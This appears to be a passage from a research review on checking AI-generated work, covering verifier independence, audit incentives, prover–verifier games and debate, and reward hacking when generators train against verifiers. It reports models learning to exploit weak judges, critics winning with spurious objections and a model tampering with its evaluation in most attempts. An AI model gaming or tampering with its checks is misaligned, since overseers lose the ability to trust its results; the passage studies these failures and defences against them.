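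A second model costs little more if it is already available, and there is better evidence that it finds different errors. It should review at least roughly as well as the first. A model's name and vendor don't show how independent it is of the generator, so Ghanem proposes measuring the pair by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the generator's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from other sources. A ratio of one indicates independence. If the verifier misses 60% of the generator's flaws and 30% of the others, the ratio is two.

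Human reviewers cost more and can easily lose their independence. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict first may adopt the model's assumptions, much as two models can reach a false consensus. Ghanem cites evidence that people rely less on a machine's answer if they have to form their own judgement before seeing it.

Getting the specification from a separate source can take the most work, because somebody has to know what the users need. It is also the only one of these separations that could have caught the deposits missing from the HireNimbus contract.

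### A checker of another kind

A checker can work differently from the generator and still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Both kinds of model judged essays, chatbot replies and other texts against rubrics, with human ratings as the correct answers. On the items where one decision model, Jev, made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent, about 50% of the verdicts would have matched.

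One possible reason is that a model with a new output format can still be built from an existing language model. Perplexity's Decider, the other decision model, is adapted from a Qwen language model, and the language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors. Another possible reason is that no judge knew the human raters' unwritten conventions. On six of the seven sets of texts with graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters did. If the unwritten conventions are the explanation, all the judges were missing the same part of the specification, and adding different judges wouldn't supply it.

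Lean's kernel is different in a more useful way. It has no training data and applies fixed rules, so it rejects a persuasive but invalid step as easily as a clumsy one. If the kernel is correct, its miss rate m₁ for invalid steps is zero. Both terms of the joint-miss formula are then zero whatever the other checker does, so there is no need to estimate a correlation.

The kernel's miss rate is 100% when the formal statement isn't what the reader intended, so the square root in the formula is again zero and the chance that both checkers miss the defect is m₂. Ghanem makes the general point that such tools are weak in coverage rather than independence.

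Freivalds' test for matrix products has a similar advantage, because its guarantee covers every kind of mistake and its repeated trials are independent of each other.

Different kinds of checker can also err in opposite directions. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rule-based program that compared mathematical answers with a key. It accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the correct ones. Such rejections usually mean that the rules don't recognise another way of writing the same answer. A language model checking answers to the same problems accepted a third of the wrong ones.

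Using a different method helps little if that method finds almost nothing. The standard analysis tools that Blain and Noiseux tried found so little that adding them to a language model's review could have exposed at most two more vulnerable programs, no matter how independent the tools' misses were from the model's.

When a proof or an exhaustive test covers the relevant defects, the specification still needs to be independent of the generator. A generator that believes every fourth year is a leap year could state that rule in Lean and prove that its function follows it, and the kernel would accept the proof. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis avoided this problem because its statement came from Mathlib.

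## Incentives: what the verifier gains by checking well

A verifier can be fully independent of the generator and still gain nothing by checking its work. A human checker may be motivated by money, spare time or the next contract. These don't motivate an AI model, but training shapes its behaviour with *rewards*, numbers that score what it produces. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in a limited sense. A model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes it more likely to do it, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

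### Three simple rewards

One scheme gives the verifier a point for each real defect it reports. This alone rewards flagging everything, so suppose the scheme also deducts half a point for each false alarm. The verifier in the first worked example caught 140 defects and raised 80 false alarms, so it would score 100 points. Flagging all 1,000 artifacts would score −200, so honest checking scores higher. But with the better generator, the same verifier caught 14 defects and raised 98 false alarms. It would score −35, so it would do better to report nothing.

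A deduction of a tenth of a point would work with both generators, but whoever sets it would have to know the error rates first. It would also stop working if the generator improved until only 1% of its artifacts were defective.

Someone who doesn't know which artifacts are defective might instead reward a verifier for agreeing with a second one. Suppose the second verifier has the same error rates as in the worked example, so it passes 780 of the 1,000 artifacts. A verifier that approves everything unread agrees with it 78.0% of the time. A verifier that checks honestly agrees 77.2% of the time, if it has the same error rates and the two make errors independently. With the better generator, the figures are 88.8% and 81.5%. Approving everything scores higher because most artifacts are sound and the second verifier passes most of them.

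Rewarding speed leads to skimming, and so does leaving the verifier to bear the cost of checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who can hand a task to an AI system and then decide how carefully to check the result. Checking is worth the effort only if

$$P(\text{AI error}) \times P(\text{check finds it}) \times \text{gain from fixing it} > \text{cost of checking}$$

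Suppose a check takes an employee an hour and finds 70% of errors, and each error found saves the employee eight hours. If 20% of the AI system's work is defective, a check saves 1.12 hours on average, so it is just worth doing. If 2% is defective, it saves about seven minutes. If the employer loses 100 hours to each error, the check saves the employer 1.4 hours on average even at 2%, but the employee still has no reason to do it.

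Huang and colleagues don't assume that the employee is lazy or trusts the AI system too much. They also find that behaviour can change abruptly, so that of two employees with almost the same ability to check, one may do the task by hand and the other may hand it to the AI system without checking the result.

### The inspection game

A heavier penalty for bad work may only lead to less checking. Agarwal and colleagues show why with a version of the *inspection game*, a standard model of law enforcement. The generator chooses between good work and bad work that looks convincing. The verifier chooses whether to audit, and in the basic version an audit always reveals whether the work is good.

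Each audit costs the verifier something. It also earns a reward if the work turns out to be bad, and pays a further cost for a false alarm if the work is good. If a share g of the work is good, the average payoff from an audit is

$$(1-g)\times\text{catch reward} - g\times\text{false-alarm cost} - \text{audit cost}$$

The verifier should audit everything if the payoff from auditing is positive and nothing if it is negative. If the payoff is zero, any amount of auditing is equally good.

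The generator gets an extra gain from bad work, which it keeps even if the verifier catches it. But if an audit exposes bad work, the generator gets a penalty instead of its normal reward. Let q be the share of work that the verifier audits. Bad work then costs the generator, on average, q times the gap between reward and penalty. The generator has no preference when this cost equals the gain. In *equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, both conditions hold:

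$$g=\frac{\text{catch reward}-\text{audit cost}}{\text{catch reward}+\text{false-alarm cost}},\qquad q=\frac{\text{gain from cheating}}{\text{reward}-\text{penalty}}$$

If the catch reward is 1, the audit cost is 0.1, the false-alarm cost is 0.5, the gain from cheating is 0.2 and the gap is 1, then (1 − 0.1)/(1 + 0.5) = 60% of the work is good, and the verifier audits 0.2/1 = 20% of all work. The table varies one of these numbers at a time.

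| Change | Good work | Work audited | Bad work that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Gap between reward and penalty doubled | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| Gain from cheating halved | 60% | 10% | 36% |
| False-alarm cost halved | 72% | 20% | 22% |
| Audit cost halved | 63% | 20% | 29% |
| Catch reward doubled | 76% | 20% | 19% |

Doubling the gap makes cheating less attractive at first, so the generator does more good work. Audits then find less and lose the verifier more reward than they earn, so it audits less often, until cheating becomes worthwhile again. The equilibrium has as much bad work as before, and more of it gets through unaudited. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1990 paper by George Tsebelis, *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. Reducing what the verifier loses on a false alarm does help, because the verifier will then keep auditing even when most of the work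 is good.

This result depends on the verifier being free to stop auditing. Suppose a client commits in advance to auditing 25% of the work, whatever the audits find. With the original numbers, the generator now loses 0.25 on average by cheating and gains 0.2, so it does only good work. A larger penalty helps here, because with the gap doubled, any audit rate above 10% is enough.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study commitments of this kind in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, using examples such as welfare applicants who might understate their savings to qualify. They prove that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the organisation that sets the audit rates, even if applicants respond in the way that is worst for it. But such a commitment is hard to keep, because once all the work in the example is good, every audit costs the verifier 0.6 and finds nothing.

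Without a commitment, play is unlikely to settle at 60% good work and 20% audits. If the verifier audits slightly less than 20% of the work, the generator gains by cheating, so it cheats more. When less than 60% of the work is good, the verifier gains by auditing, so it audits more. The generator then does better with good work, and once it does enough of it, the verifier audits less and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium neither side has a reason to change, but nothing returns them to it after a small disturbance. Agarwal and colleagues add that training may be unable to give two models exactly these rates. They therefore propose changing the rewards during training to keep the models close to good work with few audits, a state that no fixed rewards make stable in the basic game.

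### Training a coder and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. The generator writes a Python program or declines the task. The verifier then reads the task and the program, and either writes one test meant to make the program fail or declines to object. After each round of training, a controller chooses among eight sets of rewards, favouring those that have recently led to high scores on separate tasks. On those tasks, a correct program that the verifier leaves alone scores 1, a wrong program that it catches scores 0.5, a wrong program that it misses scores −1, and a declined task scores 0.1.

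The researchers compared the result with three baselines trained for the same number of steps. At the start, 61.9% of the model's responses to the validation tasks were wrong programs, which the paper calls hallucinations.

| Training | Wrong programs at the end, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 62.2% |
| Both models, fixed reward for right or wrong | 60.8% |
| Both models, fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
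| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% lower than the best baseline. But each method had only one training run, and the generator achieved much of the reduction by declining more tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, it gave wrong programs for 57% of tasks, compared with 84% under the fixed right-or-wrong reward, but it solved fewer tasks.

When the researchers forced the trained model to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, 85% of its programs failed, about the same as for the original model. So the training seems to have taught it mainly when to decline, at least on these problems. It chose well which tasks to decline, since 99% of its answers to those tasks failed when it was forced to attempt them.

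The run with fixed default rewards clearly shows the problem in the inspection game. As the generator improved, auditing stopped being worthwhile for the verifier, and by round 46 of 80 the verifier was declining to object 99.7% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the number of objections would have thought the generator was doing extremely well.

Rewards for declining can fail in a similar way. In another test, the researchers trained the generator alone and gave it a positive reward for each task it declined, and it ended up declining almost everything.

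### Prover–verifier games

The verifier in the inspection game only decides whether to inspect. A *prover–verifier game* also trains the generator, here called the prover, to help a weaker verifier reach a verdict. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) sets two requirements for the verifier. It must almost always accept a sound artifact when an honest prover helps it, and almost always reject a defective one whatever the prover tells it. The graph checker described earlier, which secretly picks and shuffles one of two graphs, meets a requirement like the second.

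In the main version of the game, the prover gains whenever the verifier accepts an artifact, sound or not, while the verifier gains only from correct verdicts. If the verifier must first commit to how it will ask questions, and the prover then responds as persuasively as it can, the verifier does best with questions that a prover can answer convincingly only when the artifact is sound. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the equilibria of this game correspond to reliable ways of checking, if one exists for the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

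They tested the idea on Python programs. For each problem, they took two correct human solutions and had a model put a subtle bug in one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training. The best two methods, one of which let the verifier question two provers separately, improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Most methods also reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts.

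Part of that lead may come from a fault in the training. In each round, the models learned only from cases in which the verifier had been right. A verifier that rejected too many programs therefore had few examples of accepting a sound one to learn from, and learned to reject even more. This badly affected the verifier trained alone. When the researchers replaced some of the verifiers' verdicts with the correct ones, its average accuracy rose a lot, while accuracy under the methods with provers changed only a little. Under every method, there were then fewer programs that the verifier always got wrong.

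An earlier experiment by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues in 2024 used such a game to make solutions to mathematics problems easier for people to follow, and showed that this can make the answers less accurate. According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the trained model got about 60% of grade-school problems right, while a model trained only for correct answers got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*.

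Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by splitting the prover in two. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check. The translator earns rewards for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In a second role, it earns rewards for writing convincing arguments for wrong answers, which gives the verifier practice at resisting them.

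On a set of school problems, the solver got 57.0% right alone and 56.9% with the translator. A single model trained on both goals got 22.3%. The translations became shorter and more structured, but nobody measured whether people found them easier to check. A translator that keeps the solver's answer also keeps any mistakes in it, so this arrangement is useful only if the clearer version helps the verifier notice those mistakes.

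### Debate

In *debate*, a second model argues against the first, and a judge hears both and decides which one wins. Each model earns a reward for winning. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) trained one model as both generator and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. The generator writes a solution, the critic writes an objection, and a weaker model judges the exchange eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

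The generator reached 74.7% accuracy when trained with a critic, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas without one it fell as the generator learned to exploit the judge's errors. This stability is probably more useful than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

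The critic's reward has a weakness similar to that of a reward for each flaw reported. When the solution is correct, the critic can win only by persuading the judge otherwise. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance, but it also keeps the critic from explaining a complicated error properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the players to mislead the judge unless somebody restricts them. They describe a similar study by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

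A critic that is allowed to agree with the generator avoids this conflict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested such critics on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. It compared judges given a critic's response with judges given only the generator's defense of its answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and its false-rejection rate hardly changed.

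In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer for itself much less often once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can test whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks what it says.

People may benefit more from debate than weaker models do. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges correct their mistakes but didn't help AI judges correct theirs.

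### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In all these games, the person who designs the rewards wants correct verdicts, but this isn't true when the producer picks the verifier and pays for a favourable report. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) shows how much this arrangement can matter, using a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories.

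The old system had strict rules on paper. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report, and an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, which suggests that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. An auditor with a reputation for leniency could also expect more business.

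The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a reformed system with four parts:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
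- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the legal limit. The reforms cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under each. This makes it unlikely that the reforms simply attracted more honest auditors. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

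The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other, since backchecks alone would do little if auditors still needed factories to rehire them, and higher fees alone would leave room for bribes. They also have some non-randomized evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year.

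### When the producer chooses an AI verifier

A software company that has to convince customers or a regulator that its product is safe is in much the same position as a Gujarat factory if it chooses and pays for its own AI verifier. Other people bear part of the damage when a defect gets through. (The conflict is weaker when a company reviews code for its own use, because it suffers from the bugs that the reviewer misses.)

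The company can also shop for a verdict much more easily than a factory can. It can run five models on the same program in an afternoon and show the customer only the most favorable report. Suppose each model passes 30% of defective programs and their errors are independent. Then at least one of the five will pass a defective program 83% of the time. Independent errors make this worse, since the figure would be only 30% if all five models made the same errors. If the customer or regulator picks the verifier at random and counts its first verdict, the company can't choose among reports.

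Central payment changes the incentives of the firm that sells the verifier, since the model itself gains nothing from a fee. If producers choose which firm checks their work, that firm has a reason to tune its model to object less. The size of the fee also matters, because it pays for computing time. If the fee covers reading a program but not running it, the review will be superficial, much as the price paid in Gujarat bought audits that lacked some of the measurements.

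Accuracy pay carries over less directly. It can encourage the supplier to improve its model, but promising the supplier a bonus won't make a deployed model check more carefully. Somebody has to use the accuracy scores to retrain or replace the model. Payment also can't make up for a lack of ability. The Gujarat auditors could have measured pollution correctly all along, whereas a model that misses a bug may be unable to find it. Random assignment also achieves little if all the verifiers on the list run on the same model.

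Backchecks may work better for software than for pollution, because two verifiers can examine exactly the same file, while emissions can change between visits. Agarwal and colleagues propose a version in which a more reliable, more expensive judge reviews every artifact that the verifier flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. Neither the generator nor the verifier knows which ones the judge will review. If the judge finds a missed defect, both can lose rewards, so the verifier can't do well just by flagging nothing.

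The random sample also gives an estimate of how many defects the verifier misses. In the first worked example, the verifier passed 780 artifacts, of which 60 were defective. A judge who reviewed 5% of them would see 39, with three defective on average. Each reviewed artifact stands for 20, so the estimate would be 60. With such a small sample, though, the judge could easily find one defect or five, which would give an estimate of 20 or 100.

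Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this scheme in their experiment. It also depends on the judge. The Gujarat engineers could repeat a measurement with standard equipment, but there may be no such measurement for a long written proof or a research report. In that case, the estimate covers only the defects that the judge can recognise.

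## When the generator is trained or revised against the verifier

Most of the error rates so far come from fixed collections of artifacts. They can become very inaccurate when the generator's next attempt depends on the verifier's last verdict.

### Trying until something passes

This can happen without any training. In *best-of-n selection*, the generator writes n candidates and the user keeps one that the verifier accepts or rates highest. This is like a company shopping among verifiers, except that the user adds attempts instead of verifiers. If the generator can't do a task, and the verifier from the first worked example accepts each wrong attempt independently with a 30% chance, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

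More attempts do much less harm when the generator usually gets the task right. If 80% of attempts are sound, the first one to pass is defective only 7.7% of the time, however many attempts the user allows.

In repeated revision, the generator receives the verifier's objections and edits the artifact until none remain. An edit may repair the defect or only stop the verifier from detecting it.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the generator writes several answers to the same task and the verifier scores each 1 or 0. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A false acceptance therefore lets one bad answer through and makes the generator more likely to write similar ones later.

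### How random errors slow learning

*Checking the Checkers*, which covers 58 studies, sets out a simple model of this. Suppose the verifier accepts a defective answer with probability a and rejects a sound one with probability b, whatever else is true of the answer. A sound answer then earns 1 − b on average and a defective one earns a. The difference is

$$J = (1 - b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Training compares each answer with its group's average, so this difference is what matters. It is the same as the *VerifierBench* score, except that a perfect verifier gets 1 instead of 100.

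With 20% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, sound answers earn 0.9 on average and defective ones 0.2, so J = 0.7. If half the answers in a group are sound, the average reward is 0.55. Sound answers then score 0.35 above the average, compared with 0.5 under a perfect verifier, so the learning signal is 70% as strong. (Many training methods also divide by the spread of the rewards, which changes the factor somewhat.)

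When J is 0, sound and defective answers receive the same average reward, so the reward gives no signal to train on. When J is below 0, defective answers receive a higher average reward, so training makes the generator worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for the share p of a generator's answers to a task that are defective. In the simplest case it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

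Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether p falls or rises. If the generator never solves the task, p is 1 and stays there even with a perfect verifier, because there are no sound answers to reinforce.

To test this, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed some of the verifier's verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

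| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results fall in the order that J predicts, with false acceptances doing slightly more harm than false rejections when J is 0.3. The theory also predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect verifier, but these runs were too short to test that. The prediction doesn't hold if training penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as many methods do. In that case, a lower J lowers the accuracy the model eventually reaches.

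Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In *Checking the Checkers*, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with just 30% reversed, although errors at that level (J = 0.4) should only have slowed its learning.

### Errors that the generator can learn to cause

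The formula for J assumes that the verifier's mistakes don't depend on how an answer is written. Real verifiers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors *systematic*. A generator can learn to produce such answers or avoid them, so the verifier's error rates change during training.

In one experiment, two small models were trained on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which they got right about 20% of the time at first. Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer in the language the models normally used, so its false-rejection rate was close to 100% at the start. The models learned to avoid these rejections and then improved at arithmetic.

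False acceptances did more damage. In two experiments, the verifier accepted any answer, right or wrong, that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* reports that accuracy stalled at 64.3% with one word and fell to 0.6% with the other, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier. With the first word, the model still worked through the sums and added the word to its answers. The second word was associated with answers that set up a calculation, didn't carry it out, and then gave an arbitrary number, and training reinforced that style along with the word.

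Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and A*(y) is how far answer y scores above or below its group's average under a perfect verifier. When the pattern is common, accuracy tends to stall if C is positive, because the generator learns the pattern alongside mostly correct work, and tends to collapse if C is negative. A rare pattern with a negative C usually disappears, because sound answers without it also earn rewards.

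Another experiment shows why an error rate measured before training is a poor guide to how training will turn out. The verifier accepted any number within a certain distance of the right answer, above or below. By about step 50 of 500 it was accepting nearly every answer, and learning stalled. A stricter version accepted wrong answers on one side only. It had a lower false-acceptance rate at the start, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate. A likely reason is that the safest number to aim for was now slightly too high or too low, whereas before it had been the right answer.

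J can therefore start close to 1 and fall close to 0. Once the generator has learned to get every answer accepted, the verifier's rewards no longer distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody deliberately weakened. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training a generator against a language-model judge turned 94% of the generator's outputs into the same stock phrase. In another study, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly onto outputs with no solution.

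A more accurate verifier can be worse to train against. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared rule-based programs with language models as verifiers of mathematical answers. The language models were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to exploit during training. The rule-based programs often rejected correct answers, especially those from stronger generators. The paper recommends rule-based programs where their precision and recall are both high, and a combination of the two elsewhere.

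### A leaky test suite that did little harm

A weak test suite makes systematic errors too, because it accepts the same wrong program every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured how this affects training, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks. In half of the runs, the model was rewarded for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and in the other half for passing a different set of about 100 per task. Everything else was the same.

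After 400 steps, the training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On new tasks, all graded with the larger test suites, the model trained on the original tests was 0.20 points behind. Anyone who watched only the training reward would have picked the wrong model, but the difference in ability was tiny. The upper 95% bound on the gap was 0.75 points, which is somewhat less reassuring given that training improved accuracy on similar new tasks by less than 3 points in total.

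The harm was small mainly because the model didn't learn to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. On tasks where particular wrong outputs kept earning rewards, Zhang found that the untrained models already produced most of those outputs.

Training compares answers within a group, which helps to explain this. If a group contains a sound program and a wrong one that passes, both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. Wrong programs get all the benefit only when no sound program in the group passes. Across the three models Zhang tested, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program. The gaps in the tests probably also differed from task to task, so a mistake that earned a reward on one task wouldn't usually work on another. In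 the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, one word worked on every problem.

The verifier also rewarded fewer wrong programs than it first appeared. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the larger suite in the main experiment and could confirm only 48% of them as wrong. Many of the others failed because the larger suite had faults or used inputs that the task didn't allow.

Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in false acceptances either, though for one model the test could easily have missed a rise of four percentage points. None of the models had more than about 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might learn a way to get wrong outputs accepted across many tasks.

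### Training verifiers for stronger generators

Even a generator that has never trained against a verifier can become harder to check as it improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator, but only 17% from a strong one. Zhang found a similar contrast with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Given a correct program and a wrong one that had passed the tests, DeepSeek rated the correct one higher 89% of the time when a small model wrote them, but only 62% when DeepSeek wrote them itself. Guessing would give 50%. A second judge did about as badly on DeepSeek's programs, which suggests that the programs themselves were harder to judge.

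*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) studied how to train verifiers that cope better with such changes. Its verifiers read two to five programs for the same task, without running them, and pick the only correct one. The training examples came from weaker generators, and the wrong programs in them failed at least half of the tests. The table shows how often verifiers of three sizes picked the correct program on new tasks. Random guessing would score 32%.

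| Programs to choose from | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| From stronger generators | 46% | 67% | 84% |
| Wrong programs almost correct | 41% | 53% | 67% |
| Altered to mislead the verifier | 41% | 65% | 84% |

The largest verifier lost little accuracy when the generators were stronger or the programs were altered to mislead it. It did much worse when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of the tests. This is a concern for training because a generator will probably write more programs that are almost correct as it improves.

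All these verifiers reasoned at length before answering and learned from verdicts they had just produced, both right and wrong. Training only on right verdicts lowered average accuracy by about 13 percentage points at every verifier size. Training on a fixed collection of earlier verdicts lowered accuracy by 23 points for the smallest verifier but only 7 for the largest, and cut the cost of training the largest by about 80%. Longer reasoning helped the larger verifiers most.

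Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tried best-of-n selection, choosing one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 programming problems. A random choice solved 15.6% of the problems, the best verifier's choice 24.8%, and a choice based on running the tests 26.2%. So the best verifier achieved almost 90% of the improvement that came from running the tests, without running any code. The generators in all these experiments were fixed, so the results don't show how well the verifiers would judge programs from a generator trained against them.

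### Defences

A *held-out check* never contributes to the generator's reward. Zhang's larger test suite was a held-out check in the runs that used the original tests for rewards. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the generator is probably exploiting the verifier. A held-out check doesn't prevent this exploitation, and it loses its value if developers keep choosing whichever version of the generator scores best on it.

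The held-out problems should also be newer than the generator. *Checking the Checkers* describes a Qwen model whose MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct rewards. One disputed explanation is that the model had already memorised many of the problems. The gain largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition.

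Fresh, unpredictable tests make it harder for a generator to learn what a particular set of tests overlooks. Freivalds' matrix check relies on the same unpredictability. In a logic benchmark cited in *Checking the Checkers*, generators learned to list the expected answers instead of finding the underlying rule. A stricter checker, which also required the answer to work on an equivalent version of the puzzle, kept the training reward in line with real performance. If a model writes the new tests, somebody still has to check them, as the SWE-bench audit showed.

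The generator also must not be able to alter the checker. In one experiment that allowed this, a model ended up tampering with the evaluation in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Running the checker in a separate environment, as Comparator does for Lean proofs, can prevent such tampering. In a test of finished agents, better-protected graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering the agents' success rate. Protecting the checker doesn't help when a wrong program passes a weak test without tampering.

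*Periodic re-measurement* means repeating backchecks throughout training, on random samples of both accepted and rejected answers. If a sample includes 100 defective answers and the verifier accepted 20 of them, the estimated false-acceptance rate is 20%, with a standard error of four percentage points, which is accurate enough to detect a rise to 90%. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring at the start and end of training. More frequent measurements would be safer, because a verifier in the arithmetic experiment became useless within 50 steps.

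A trusted checker can also replace the weaker verifier in some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using one in every tenth step was enough to get stalled training moving again, but preventing a collapse required using it in every second step. The generator usually went on exploiting the weaker verifier, but once that verifier accepted everything, the generator learned only from the trusted checker's steps.

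The table shows which errors researchers have tested these and other defences against.

| Defence | Errors in the test | Result or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out check (Zhang) | Wrong programs that pass weak tests | Exposed the inflated reward but can't prevent it |
| Larger test suite (Zhang) | The same | Removed the inflation but hardly improved ability |
| Equivalent puzzles (*Checking the Checkers*) | Listing answers instead of finding the rule | Worked in training, on one kind of task |
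| Protected grader (*Checking the Checkers*) | Tampering and other exploits by agents | Mostly tested outside training |
| Trusted checker in some steps (Egashira and colleagues) | Systematic false acceptances | Stopped stalls, but collapse needed every second step |
| Retraining a judge on inputs that fooled it (*Checking the Checkers*) | Exploitable false acceptances | Prevented eight collapses, but a new search found more such inputs |
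| Correcting rewards for known error rates (*Checking the Checkers*) | Mainly random errors | Failed on answer keys containing the model's own mistakes |

No defence reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Only seven of its studies tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. The evidence on training also comes mostly from one model family, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a generator used a Qwen model.

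## Combining checks and testing the verifier

Every check described so far misses some defects, so developers usually run several in a row. A second check is useful to the extent that it catches defects the first one missed, and it can catch far fewer of these than its overall recall suggests.

### One pipeline in numbers

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 artifacts are defective. A test suite catches 60% of the defective ones and misses 80. A reviewer that would catch half of the 200 on its own then reads everything that passed. If its misses were independent of the tests' misses, it would catch 40 of the 80 and leave 40. But if some defects are hard for both, the reviewer might catch only 35% of the 80, which is 28, and leave 52. Its recall over all 200 is still 50%, because it would catch 60% of the 120 that the tests caught, but catching those again adds nothing.

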